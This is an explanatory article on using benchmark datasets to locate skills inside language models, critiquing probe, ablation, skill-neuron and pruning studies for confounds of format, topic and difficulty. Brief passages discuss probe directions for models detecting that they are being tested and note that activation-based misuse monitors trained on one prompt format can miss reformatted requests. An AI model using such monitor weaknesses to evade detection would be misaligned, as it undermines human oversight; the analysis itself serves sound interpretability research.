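# Benchmark Datasets as Probes of Specific Skills Inside Language Models

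## What does it mean to use a benchmark to look for a skill inside a language model?

A benchmark is a published set of test items with a scoring rule, usually named after an ability such as arithmetic or logical reasoning. Developers run language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) on benchmarks and compare the answers with a key. Researchers also use benchmarks to study what happens inside a model. They give it the test items, record the numbers it computes while producing its answer, and look for a pattern they can link to the ability in the benchmark's name. If one part of the network responds strongly to grade-school arithmetic problems and weakly to trivia questions, they may conclude that this part does arithmetic.

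The practice belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute. It resembles brain mapping, in which neuroscientists give a volunteer a task in a scanner and look for the regions that respond. In both fields, it is hard to isolate a skill because two sets of tasks rarely differ in that skill alone. Arithmetic problems contain more digits than trivia questions, differ in length and layout, and may be harder. Any of these differences alone could produce the recorded pattern.

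### What researchers record and how they read it

An activation is a number that a model computes while it processes an input. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors in a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main pathway through the stack as a running total. Each layer takes the total as input and adds two updates to it, one that moves information between tokens and one that transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector at a middle layer therefore holds the sum of everything earlier layers have added, whether it concerns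 the topic, the layout or the calculation.

A unit is one component whose activation a researcher can record or switch off, such as a neuron or one coordinate of a layer's output. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated, which makes it harder to find a skill by looking at individual units.

For this reason, researchers often study directions instead of single units. A direction is a vector in the space of activations. To score how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. A popular way to find a direction is to take the difference between two average activations. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examines this method in studies of whether models can tell when someone is testing them. In these studies, researchers take the average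 activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that the model under study stays frozen. Comparing classifiers across layers shows in which layer the label is easiest to predict. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares linear probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, and adds that a probe may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it.

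Ablation means disabling chosen units or weights, for example by setting them to zero, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting from each activation vector its component along that direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as a test of whether an internal variable matters for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", so the result may not hold for kinds of input that the researcher didn't use.

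### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" can mean the dataset that provokes activity in the model or the classifier that reads that activity. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) assessed linguistic competence by "classifier-based probing on more than 200 datasets", a phrase that includes both. It is clearer to call the dataset a stimulus set and the classifier a linear probe.

The distinction between a linear probe and a stimulus set matters because they go wrong in different ways. A linear probe trained on too few examples can learn noise, which statistical checks on the classifier will detect. A stimulus set can have flaws that those checks miss, however thorough they are. For example, if every arithmetic item has a layout that no trivia item has, a classifier that is working correctly can score 100% by using layout alone.

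Researchers who record a model's activations on a benchmark are using it as a stimulus set. When they compare one model's activations on two benchmarks, the layout changes along with the skill, so either could explain a difference in the activations. This problem doesn't arise when developers rank ten models on one benchmark, because the layout is the same for all ten. A test set that works well for scoring can therefore be a poor stimulus set, and its makers had no reason to prevent this because they had only scores in mind.

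### The inference in three steps

The conclusion that a pattern of activity belongs to a skill S runs as follows:

1. The benchmark requires skill S.
2. The model uses S to answer the benchmark's items.
3. The activity that researchers record on the benchmark therefore reflects S.

Some work defines a skill by the benchmark used to test it. Barez and colleagues describe research that looks for circuits, small subnetworks that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. In this research, a capability is "defined as a dataset of queries that exercise it", and a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This is harmless as long as the conclusion is only about the dataset. But naming the circuit after the skill makes an empirical claim about the skill itself, which nobody has tested.

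Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used benchmarks to link skills to modules (blocks of weights) in three models of the Llama family. They collected 174 multiple-choice datasets and had ChatGPT 3.5 label up to 100 questions from each with the skills required, chosen from a list based on cognitive science. They then estimated how much each module mattered for each dataset, using a pruning method that removes nonessential weights. Multiplying the skill-by-dataset table by the dataset-by-module table gave each module a score for each skill, which is high if the module matters on datasets whose questions often need that skill.

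That procedure connects skills to modules only through datasets and never measures a skill directly. Because of the multiplication, two skills that ChatGPT assigned to the same datasets in the same proportions would receive the same ranking of modules, regardless of how the model handles them. The groups of skills that shared modules did not match categories such as memory or language. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as a fact about the models, but it could also result from the datasets and labels used to connect skills to modules.

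### Where the inference can break

Most benchmark items require several skills at once. A word problem about the price of apples requires multiplication, reading, keeping track of quantities, and perhaps knowing that a dozen is twelve. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, the labels for reasoning, working memory, problem solving and planning are all common across the multiple-choice sets. Activity inside a model on such a benchmark could come from any of these skills, even though the benchmark is named after only one. Two tests of the same ability can also give different results. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, an older method for representing words as vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one kind of analogy test but scored below 30% on a larger analogy benchmark.

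Even when a person would need the skill to answer a question, the model may take a shortcut. It may have seen the question in training, rule out implausible answer options, or rely on a regularity in the wording. Researchers built the dataset HANS to expose shortcuts based on wording in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) reports a search for neurons whose activation correlates with labels on HANS items. Although the official task was the same for every item, the activity of the selected neurons varied clearly with the shortcut the item was built around. Averaging over the whole dataset and labeling the result "inference" would have hidden this variation.

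The model may also use S while the recorded difference comes from something else, such as topic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that simple factual probes, which learn to tell true statements from false ones, often rely on a subject such as geography. To prevent this, the paper pooled statements about cities with Spanish–English translations and counterfactuals, so that a probe could not rely on any single subject. For a contrast that targeted multi-step reasoning, both classes of item had the same question-and-answer format.

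Format can be a stronger confound than topic. Noël measured the effect of format in a dataset of 400 prompts, some labelled as tests and some as ordinary use, on which other researchers had scored their directions. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained, and no activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen item from one group ranks above a randomly chosen item from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The word "choice" was among the best clues because the test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Any direction that follows the format will score well on such a dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises this concern.

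A difference in difficulty can cause the same problem. If a model's uncertainty is high on one benchmark and low on the other, a unit that tracks uncertainty will look like a unit for the skill.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a layer contains information from the claim that the model relies on it. A linear probe can support the first claim. To support the second, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablation, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lee and colleagues also argue that either claim is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

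Their survey describes a case in which a probe's accuracy depended on how researchers defined the feature. Researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello. Accuracy was 62–75% when the labels were "black" and "white", but reached 99% when they were "mine" and "yours". The model already contained the information about the board, but represented it differently from how the researchers first labeled it. A benchmark's name is also a label that people chose, and the model may represent the benchmark's items using different categories.

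### A worked example in two dimensions

In an invented example, a layer has only two coordinates. The first represents a skill and is 1 when the model does arithmetic and 0 when it does not. The second represents the format and is 3 for the layout of an arithmetic benchmark and 0 for the layout of a trivia benchmark. The layer's average activation is then (1, 3) on the arithmetic set and (0, 0) on the trivia set.

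A researcher who doesn't know this subtracts the trivia average from the arithmetic average and gets (1, 3). Dividing by its length, √10, gives the direction (1, 3)/√10, or about (0.32, 0.95). Along this direction the arithmetic average scores √10, about 3.16, and the trivia average scores 0. The natural threshold is the midpoint, about 1.58. If individual items lie close to their averages, the classifier labels all of them correctly, including new items from the same two benchmarks.

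Its errors appear only when a question changes format:

| Question | Activation (skill, format) | Score | Label from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the arithmetic format | (1, 3) | 3.16 | arithmetic |
| Trivia in the trivia format | (0, 0) | 0 | trivia |
| Trivia in the arithmetic format | (0, 3) | 2.85 | arithmetic |
| Arithmetic in the trivia format | (1, 0) | 0.32 | trivia |

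The classifier gets both new combinations wrong. The activations do encode the skill in a separate coordinate, but the skill contributes only a tenth of the score that separates the two benchmarks, and the format contributes the rest.

Ablation on the original benchmark would not reveal the problem. Removing the direction from an arithmetic item at (1, 3) leaves (0, 0), so no skill signal remains. The model would presumably fail the item, and the researcher would take this as confirmation. But removing the same direction from an arithmetic question in the trivia format, at (1, 0), leaves (0.9, −0.3), so nine-tenths of the skill signal remains.

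A better comparison set solves this problem. If the researcher rewrites the trivia questions in the arithmetic format, their average becomes (0, 3), and the difference between the sets is (1, 0), which contains only the skill. Functional localizers, a tool from neuroscience, use matched comparisons of this kind. Real layers, however, have thousands of coordinates, and the researcher doesn't know in advance what each one represents.

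### What depends on the answer

Barez and colleagues call localisation, or finding where a skill sits in a model, a standard first step towards editing the model's knowledge or steering its behaviour. Suppose a developer wants to remove a dangerous skill and uses a multiple-choice benchmark to locate it. If the parts they find instead handle the multiple-choice layout, editing them will lower the benchmark score but leave the skill available to anyone who asks in plain prose.

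Monitoring has the same weakness. Systems that read a model's text to catch misuse add delay and require extra computation, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents classifiers on activations as a promising alternative. A monitor that has learned the format of its training prompts will miss the same request in another form, with no sign that it has failed. Barez and colleagues report a related failure for steering vectors, which are directions that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, which suggests that they captured surface patterns.

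Two benchmarks can engage the same units inside a model without testing the same ability. For example, a multiple-choice law exam and a multiple-choice chemistry exam would both engage whatever units pick a letter from a list of options. Bhandari and colleagues link skills by the modules they share, and since all 174 of their datasets are multiple-choice, some of that overlap may come from the format.

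## How is a set of test questions turned into a map of skill-related neurons or weights?

Researchers use two kinds of methods to turn a test set into a list of components inside a model. The first scores each neuron by how well its activation predicts an item's label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The items compared usually come from one dataset, so they share a layout. The second method, pruning, removes weights and records which ones the model needs for a given dataset. It compares whole datasets, which can differ in layout, topic and difficulty as well as in the skill they test.

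### Scoring neurons by how well they predict a label

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "skill neuron" in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. For every neuron, this network multiplies the token's vector x by the neuron's weights k, adds a constant b and applies a nonlinear function f. The result, f(x·k + b), is the neuron's activation on that token.

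A neuron has a different activation on every token of a sentence, but the method needs one number per sentence. Wang and colleagues obtained it through prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task with little compute by training only extra vectors, called soft prompts, placed in front of the input. They then read each neuron's activation at the position of a soft prompt. Earlier studies had taken the average or maximum over the words of the sentence, which turned up hardly any highly predictive neurons.

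For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the neuron's activation at one soft-prompt position over the training set. This average is the baseline.
2. Go through a separate set of items. Count an activation above the baseline as a prediction of label 1, and any other activation as a prediction of label 0. The share of correct predictions is the neuron's accuracy.
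3. Take the larger of accuracy and 1 − accuracy. A neuron that is reliably low on positive items is as informative as one that is reliably high.
4. Keep the best soft-prompt position, repeat the procedure with five separately trained groups of soft prompts, and average the five results. This average is the neuron's predictivity.

Suppose a neuron is above its baseline on 10 of 50 positive reviews and on 45 of 50 negative ones. If activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of "positive", the neuron classifies 10 positive and 5 negative reviews correctly, so its accuracy is 0.15 and its predictivity at that position is 0.85. The neurons with the highest predictivity are the skill neurons. For tasks with three or more labels, Wang and colleagues split the task into two-way questions and take equal numbers of neurons from each.

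They applied the method to seven English classification tasks covering sentiment, topic and natural language inference. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the single best neuron reached 91.6% accuracy, against 91.8% for the whole model after prompt tuning. On IMDB, which has longer film reviews, the best neuron reached 92.0%, against 91.6% for the model. The weakest result was on tweets with three sentiment labels, where a classifier using the best neuron from each two-way question reached 56.0%, against 70.0% for the model.

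Wang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons were only tracking the label word that the model fills in as its answer. They replaced the label words with random ones, and the new rankings of neurons had an average correlation of 0.87 with each other. Tasks of the same type also produced similar rankings, and adding random noise to the top neurons reduced accuracy more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons.

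They also ran the search on an untrained network with random weights. On SST-2, its best neurons reached 52.8%, compared with 78.1% for the trained model with random soft prompts, which supports their view that skill neurons form during the model's original training. But on two topic datasets, the untrained network's best neurons reached 62.7% and 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. An untrained network has no skill at classifying topics, so neurons can score above chance without any skill. This may happen because different words produce different activations even when the weights are random, or because the search keeps the best of tens of thousands of neurons.

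The items in a sentiment dataset share a layout, so a neuron can't use layout to separate positive from negative reviews, but it could still rely on wording that tends to accompany one label. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) provide evidence on this in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*. They repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5-base, which encodes the input in one stack of layers and generates the output in another. They compared the neuron rankings on three ordinary datasets with the rankings on adversarial versions of the same datasets, which contain typos, synonyms, paraphrases and distracting text designed to mislead models while preserving the meaning.

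If a ranking reflects the skill, it should stay similar after these changes. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 to 0.84 in T5 but only −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's rankings were almost unrelated. T5 has many neurons that are nearly always inactive and therefore always rank low, which raises its correlations. Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for this and still found a large difference between the models.

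The result for RoBERTa has two possible explanations. The neurons may have tracked wording, which the alterations disrupted, or the model may have stopped using the skill, since its accuracy fell below chance, to between 37% and 45%. The adversarial items were designed against models of RoBERTa's type. T5's results complicate the second explanation, because its ranking carried over even though its accuracy on the altered sentiment items also fell below chance (45%).

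Ackermann and Ohmer also found that, on the adversarial datasets, almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. A neuron can therefore predict the right answer without contributing to the model's answer, and they suggest that some highly predictive neurons are not skill neurons.

### Replacing the answer label with another measurement

The original method works only on classification tasks and looks only for neurons that predict the correct answer. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* removes both restrictions. It assigns each item a number m, the auxiliary metric, which can represent any property of the item or of the model's response. For example, m can be a label for the kind of item, or the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

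The method then computes the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation a and the metric m over all items:

r = Σ(a − ā)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here ā and m̄ are the averages. The correlation is 1 or −1 when the activation and the metric lie on a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Researchers select the neurons with the largest correlations, positive or negative, and read the items on which those neurons are most and least active. If the metric is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, they select neurons that predict the class, as Wang and colleagues did.

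The experiments used a Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights. Because this model processes text from left to right, the 20 soft-prompt vectors came after the question so that they could take in information from it.

One experiment adapted Skill-Mix, a framework for prompting models to write text that uses chosen skills. GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs that required either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and the metric recorded which skill each pair targeted. The search found a group of neurons with clearly different activations on the two kinds of pair. But questions about balls, boxes and tables also differ from metaphors in vocabulary and topic, so a neuron that responds to words for objects and positions would show the same difference. The label is also uncertain, because the answer in the sample item doesn't follow from the question. A ball is to the right of a box and the box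 is on a table, and the answer given is that the ball is to the right of the table, but the ball could be on the table too.

The experiment on HANS, the inference dataset built around shortcuts, kept the task constant. The metric was whether an item was built around lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Most neurons had correlations with this metric near zero, and the ten strongest correlations were 0.43 or more. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation, so a neuron at that threshold is a weak indicator of the shortcut on its own.

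In the third experiment, the researchers had no labels for the kind of item. They took multiple-choice arithmetic problems from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and used the model's loss as the metric. The ten items on which the selected neuron was least active were all multiplication problems whose answer one can pick out from the last digit alone. For example, the product of 56,510 and 52,373 must end in 0 because 0 × 3 = 0, and the correct option was 2,959,598,230. The researchers then split all the items by whether they had this shortcut, and the neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups.

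A researcher who compared this arithmetic set with a trivia set could easily have called the same neuron a multiplication neuron. But its activity follows a property of the answer options the test's makers chose, which a person solving the problem on paper would never need. The paper describes its findings as correlational and leaves causal tests to later work, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model uses the shortcut.

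### Twenty-two tasks in one multiple-choice format

Most searches for skill neurons covered a few tasks. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, assembled a wider collection, MCEval8K, with 22 tasks in six groups: linguistics, content classification, natural language inference, factual knowledge, self-reflection (detecting hallucination, toxicity and stereotypes) and multilingual tasks. Each task has 8,000 items except stereotype detection, which has 4,230.

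The method requires single-token answers, so Zhao and colleagues put every task in a multiple-choice format. Where a source dataset had no options, they sampled wrong answers to go with the right one. They also balanced how often each option was correct, which stops a classifier from scoring well by always choosing the same letter. The common format makes the tasks easier to compare, but it also makes choosing among given options part of every task.

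Zhao and colleagues score neurons by gradient instead of activation. The gradient measures how much the probability of an answer token changes, on a given question, when a neuron's activation changes slightly. They look for neurons whose gradient is consistently highest, or consistently lowest, for the correct option. To classify a new question, they take a majority vote over the best of these neurons.

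Llama2-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, but most tasks needed no more than 256 of them for the best result. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the vote reached 82.1%, while the model's own answers reached 52.4%, close to guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gradients capture language skills. A gap this large also means the classifier measures something other than the model's performance on the task.

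Three further results make it hard to treat the selected neurons as the location of a skill. Zhao and colleagues ranked all neurons by consistency and built classifiers from successive groups of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the last groups did better than guessing. Many other sets of neurons could therefore be used in place of the top-ranked "skill neurons".

They also varied the prompt for PAWS. Neurons chosen under one instruction worked almost equally well under another, and new examples in the prompt made little difference. But performance dropped sharply when the answer tokens changed, for instance from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b", even though the task was still to identify paraphrases. Part of the drop follows from the method, because each gradient is computed for a particular token. The selected neurons are therefore specific to both the task and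 the answer format.

The third result comes from a random forest, a more flexible classifier that combines many decision trees. On TempLAMA, which asks for the year in which a fact held and gives four options, Llama2-7B scored 24–26%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The random forest scored 100% on TempLAMA and on several other tasks, including grammatical error detection and PAWS. Zhao and colleagues attribute the forest's advantage to interactions among neurons. But because the model itself scored near chance on TempLAMA, the forest's perfect score there suggests a different explanation, such as a regularity in how the options were built or an overlap between the training and test items.

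### Finding the weights that a dataset needs

Methods in the second family work on weights. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-Tuned Language Models* took models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task, and searched for the smallest set of changed weights that would give the original model the new ability. Copying about 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights into the original model recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. This result covers one task at a time, and the paper uses "skill" for whatever the model gained by training on it.

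Bhandari and colleagues used pruning to cover many skills at once. They applied LLM-Pruner, a tool for shrinking language models, to Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model of the same family. They made a separately pruned copy of each model for each of the 174 datasets in their collection.

LLM-Pruner estimates how much the loss on a dataset would change if a weight became zero. The main term is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A second term corrects for curvature, using the squared gradients from individual questions. Weights with small estimates are candidates for removal. The tool removes connected weights as a group, either within one component, such as an attention head (block pruning), or along a path through several layers (channel pruning).

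Bhandari and colleagues then counted the remaining weights in each module, which in their study is one weight matrix in one layer. Each layer has four modules in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and three in the feed-forward part, so a model with 32 layers has 224 modules.

The score of module k for dataset j is an entry in a matrix that they call B^DM, for "dataset" and "module":

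B^DM(j, k) = (1 − |change in accuracy on dataset j|) × (share of module k's weights that remain)

If a module keeps 90% of its weights and accuracy on the dataset falls by 10 percentage points, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If accuracy falls by 40 points, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The accuracy factor is the same for every module on a given dataset, so it can't help distinguish between modules on that dataset. It controls how much each dataset counts later. Datasets on which pruning does the most damage count least, although that damage may mean that the tool removed weights the task needed. The formula also ignores the sign of the change, so it treats an improvement after pruning the same as a decline.

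### From datasets to skills by matrix multiplication

A second matrix, B^SD, connects skills to datasets. Its entry for skill i and dataset j is the number of questions in dataset j that require skill i. These counts come from ChatGPT's labels for the sampled questions. Bhandari and colleagues took the datasets from collections such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BIG-bench and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

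ChatGPT chose from a list of 53 skills in four groups: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. Some skills, such as working memory and reasoning, could apply to almost any exam question. Others, such as echoic memory (brief memory for sounds) and visual processing speed, are hard to apply to a language model reading text. The labels are ChatGPT's judgment of which skills a question requires, and they contain no information about what Llama did when it answered.

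The final step multiplies the two matrices:

B^SM(i, k) = Σ over datasets j of B^SD(i, j) × B^DM(j, k)

An invented example has two skills, two datasets with 100 questions each, and two modules. The first table gives the number of questions that ChatGPT labels with each skill:

| B^SD | Arithmetic set | Story set |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80 | 20 |
| Reading | 40 | 90 |

The second gives the module scores from pruning:

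| B^DM | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic set | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Story set | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Their product gives each module a score for each skill:

| B^SM | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 = 84 | 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.8 = 56 |
| Reading | 40 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.6 = 90 | 40 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.8 = 92 |

Module 1 scores 84 for reasoning, much higher than module 2, because it kept 90% of its strength on the arithmetic set, which contains most of the questions labelled "reasoning". If module 1 mainly processes digits, the pruning scores could be exactly the same, and the product would still make it look like a reasoning module.

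When the labels for two skills are spread over the datasets in the same proportions, the skills' scores are proportional too. In the example above, if ChatGPT had labelled 40 arithmetic questions and 10 story questions with "reading", half the counts for reasoning, the scores for reading would be 42 and 28, half of reasoning's 84 and 56.

Properties that all the datasets share cause a different error. Suppose module 2 selects a letter from the answer options and so scores 0.9 on both sets. With the original labels, its score becomes 100 × 0.9 = 90 for reasoning and 130 × 0.9 = 117 for reading. It now scores higher than module 1 on both skills, and a researcher might conclude that reasoning and reading depend on the same module, when they share only the multiple-choice format.

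The general case follows from splitting each pruning score into a part c(k), which is the same for all datasets, and a remainder d(j, k), which varies between them:

B^SM(i, k) = n(i) × c(k) + Σ over datasets j of B^SD(i, j) × d(j, k)

Here n(i) is the total number of questions labelled with skill i. The first term is the same profile of modules for every skill, multiplied by how common the skill's label is. Only the second term can distinguish skills, and only through differences between datasets.

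The shared part is probably substantial in the real data. Bhandari and colleagues report that under block pruning the module scores form two clusters, which they attribute to pruning attention and feed-forward modules as separate groups. This difference depends on module type and isn't directly connected to any skill. They also found that the pruning patterns for different groups of datasets differ from each other and from random pruning. The patterns therefore carry information about the datasets, but this test doesn't show whether that information concerns skill, topic, length or difficulty.

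### What the module communities showed

Bhandari and colleagues used the skill scores to build a network of skills and a network of modules. Two skills are strongly linked if they have high scores on the same modules, and two modules are strongly linked if they have high scores for the same skills. An algorithm then divided each network into communities, which are groups whose members are linked more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network.

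The communities of skills matched the four groups from cognitive science about as well as random groups would. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 on average for random ones, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models, at every level of pruning and with both pruning strategies. Two other measures also showed little overlap.

ChatGPT's labels alone could produce this mismatch. The list classifies working memory as a memory skill and reasoning as an executive function. If ChatGPT tends to assign these two common skills together, they will have similar counts in every dataset and therefore similar module profiles. The algorithm will then tend to put them in one community, even though the list separates them, regardless of how Llama processes the questions.

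The communities of modules had distinct mixes of skills. A chi-squared test, which checks whether frequencies differ between groups by more than chance would explain, gave p-values below 0.05 throughout. Bhandari and colleagues take this as a sign that each community reflects its own combination of skills. But the test adds little independent support, because the algorithm had grouped the modules by their skill scores, and groups formed this way tend to differ in those scores.

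A fine-tuning experiment offered a more independent check. If a community of modules specializes in certain skills, training those modules should be an efficient way to improve the model on a dataset that needs them. Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with datasets that had a similar mix of skills. They then compared four conditions:

- training only the modules in the community
- training the same number of randomly chosen modules
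- training all the modules
- no training

Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy. Training the community gave no clear advantage over training the random modules, although it changed the weights the most. The pattern was the same for both pruning strategies.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in language models are distributed. Modules form communities, but a skill depends on cooperation across the network rather than on one community. They compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having specialized regions that rely heavily on communication with each other. They also cite earlier findings that transformers store task-relevant knowledge redundantly across attention heads. The substitutable groups of neurons that Zhao and colleagues found with a different method also fit this interpretation.

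A rival explanation is that the stimulus sets did not isolate the skills. If B^SM mostly reflects which datasets ChatGPT labeled similarly, then the "right" modules were not specific to the skill, and there was no reason to expect them to do better than random ones. In that case, the experiment would have given the same result whether skills are localized in the model or spread across it.

Some details of the fine-tuning test also limit what the null result can mean. If the community contained a certain attention matrix, the random control used the same type of matrix from one or two layers away, rather than a module drawn from the whole network. Neighbouring layers may do similar work, so the control modules may have been nearly as suitable as the community itself, even for a skill confined to a few layers. The validation sets also had only 100 items, which gives each measured accuracy a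 standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Fine-tuning also measures where a model can learn, which may differ from where it already performs a skill. A model could improve on a multiple-choice dataset by adjusting almost any group of weights that affects which letter it chooses. Training all the modules gave a better result, but this is weak evidence that skills are distributed, because that condition also had the most weights to adjust.

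Questions that vary the skill but keep the format, topic and difficulty the same could help test the two explanations. Skills should still be hard to localise if they really are distributed, but clearer groups of modules should appear if the datasets were the problem. The 174 datasets can't be used for this test because each has its own fixed mixture of skills, subject and difficulty.

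## Does a benchmark call on the skill it is named after?

Using a benchmark to infer a skill inside a model starts with the claim that the benchmark requires that skill. A benchmark may require a skill of people but not of models. A person with pencil and paper has to multiply to solve the BIG-bench arithmetic items, but a model choosing among the options may only need to work out the last digit. People can judge which skills a question requires of them by reading it, and a language model that labels questions with skills can do roughly the same, but neither judgment shows which skills a model used to answer.

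Researchers have studied models in two ways to test whether a benchmark calls on the skill it is named after. Some disable the weights that seem to support a skill and measure how far the benchmark score falls. Others collect the answers of many models and look for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right.

### Disabling ten abilities in turn

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used ablation to estimate how much ten benchmarks depend on ten abilities. They based the abilities on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which describes human intelligence as a set of distinct but correlated abilities. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial, temporal, and commonsense and causal (counted as one). The other three are recalling details from a passage, recalling stored facts, and understanding how people or things in a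 passage relate to each other.

For each ability, OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. Kim and colleagues tried to design the questions so that they couldn't be answered with shortcuts. For example, each arithmetic problem contains at least one irrelevant number, and the wrong options come from typical student errors.

The procedure for one ability has four steps:

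1. Fine-tune the model on the 2,000 questions to obtain the gradient for each weight, then discard the fine-tuned model.
2. Score each weight as |gradient × weight|, which is also the main term in LLM-Pruner's estimate.
3. Return to the original model and set the top 1.024% of its MLP weights to zero. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward part of a layer.
4. Run the original and the ablated model on every benchmark.

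Kim and colleagues summarize the damage in an Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (baseline accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (baseline accuracy − chance accuracy)

If a model scores 85% on a four-option test and 70% after ablation, the AIS is (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.25, so the model lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. A score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance, and a negative score means accuracy rose.

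They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tried values from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose 1.024%, the smallest share that gave what they considered a clear signal for each ability. They did not ablate the attention weights because ablating the top 1.024% of all weights reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 77% to about 10% and made its text incoherent.

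### Quantitative weights and trivia questions

Kim and colleagues give raw accuracies after ablation for two abilities on GSM8K and NQ-Open. NQ-Open consists of factual questions that the model answers in a few words without a passage to consult. The model writes its own answer on both benchmarks, so chance accuracy is 0. The AIS values below follow from the formula.

| Benchmark | Ablated ability | Baseline | After ablation | AIS |
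|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.773 | 0.7422 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Contextual recall | 0.773 | 0.7354 | 0.05 |
| NQ-Open | Quantitative reasoning | 0.1789 | 0.1357 | 0.24 |
| NQ-Open | Contextual recall | 0.1789 | 0.1202 | 0.33 |

Without the "quantitative" weights, the model lost 4% of its arithmetic score and 24% of its trivia score. Part of this gap arises because the baseline on NQ-Open is low, so a small loss is a large proportion of it. But the trivia score also fell more in absolute terms, by 4.3 percentage points against 3.1 for arithmetic. On GSM8K, removing the contextual recall weights lowered the score slightly more than removing the quantitative weights did, although the difference was only nine of the 1,319 test questions.

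One possible explanation is that many trivia questions ask for a year or a number, and the quantitative weights may help to produce those answers. Another is that arithmetic is spread over so many weights that the model can lose some of them without much harm, while rarely mentioned facts are easier to disrupt. The selected weights may also have a general function, such as building a usable representation of the question, and NQ-Open may be the more fragile of the two benchmarks. The contextual recall result favours this last explanation. Kim and colleagues selected those weights with questions about details in a passage, yet removing them lowered the model's score by a third on a benchmark that has no passages.

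A sample answer to a GSM8K problem also suggests general damage. The problem is to find how long a woman walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour. The original model correctly answered 200 minutes. A model with ablated MLP weights calculated 8 × 60 = 480, 480 × 5 = 2,400 and 2,400 × 5 = 12,000. Every multiplication is correct, but the model misread "five minutes every hour". This is only one answer, and Kim and colleagues don't state which ability they had ablated.

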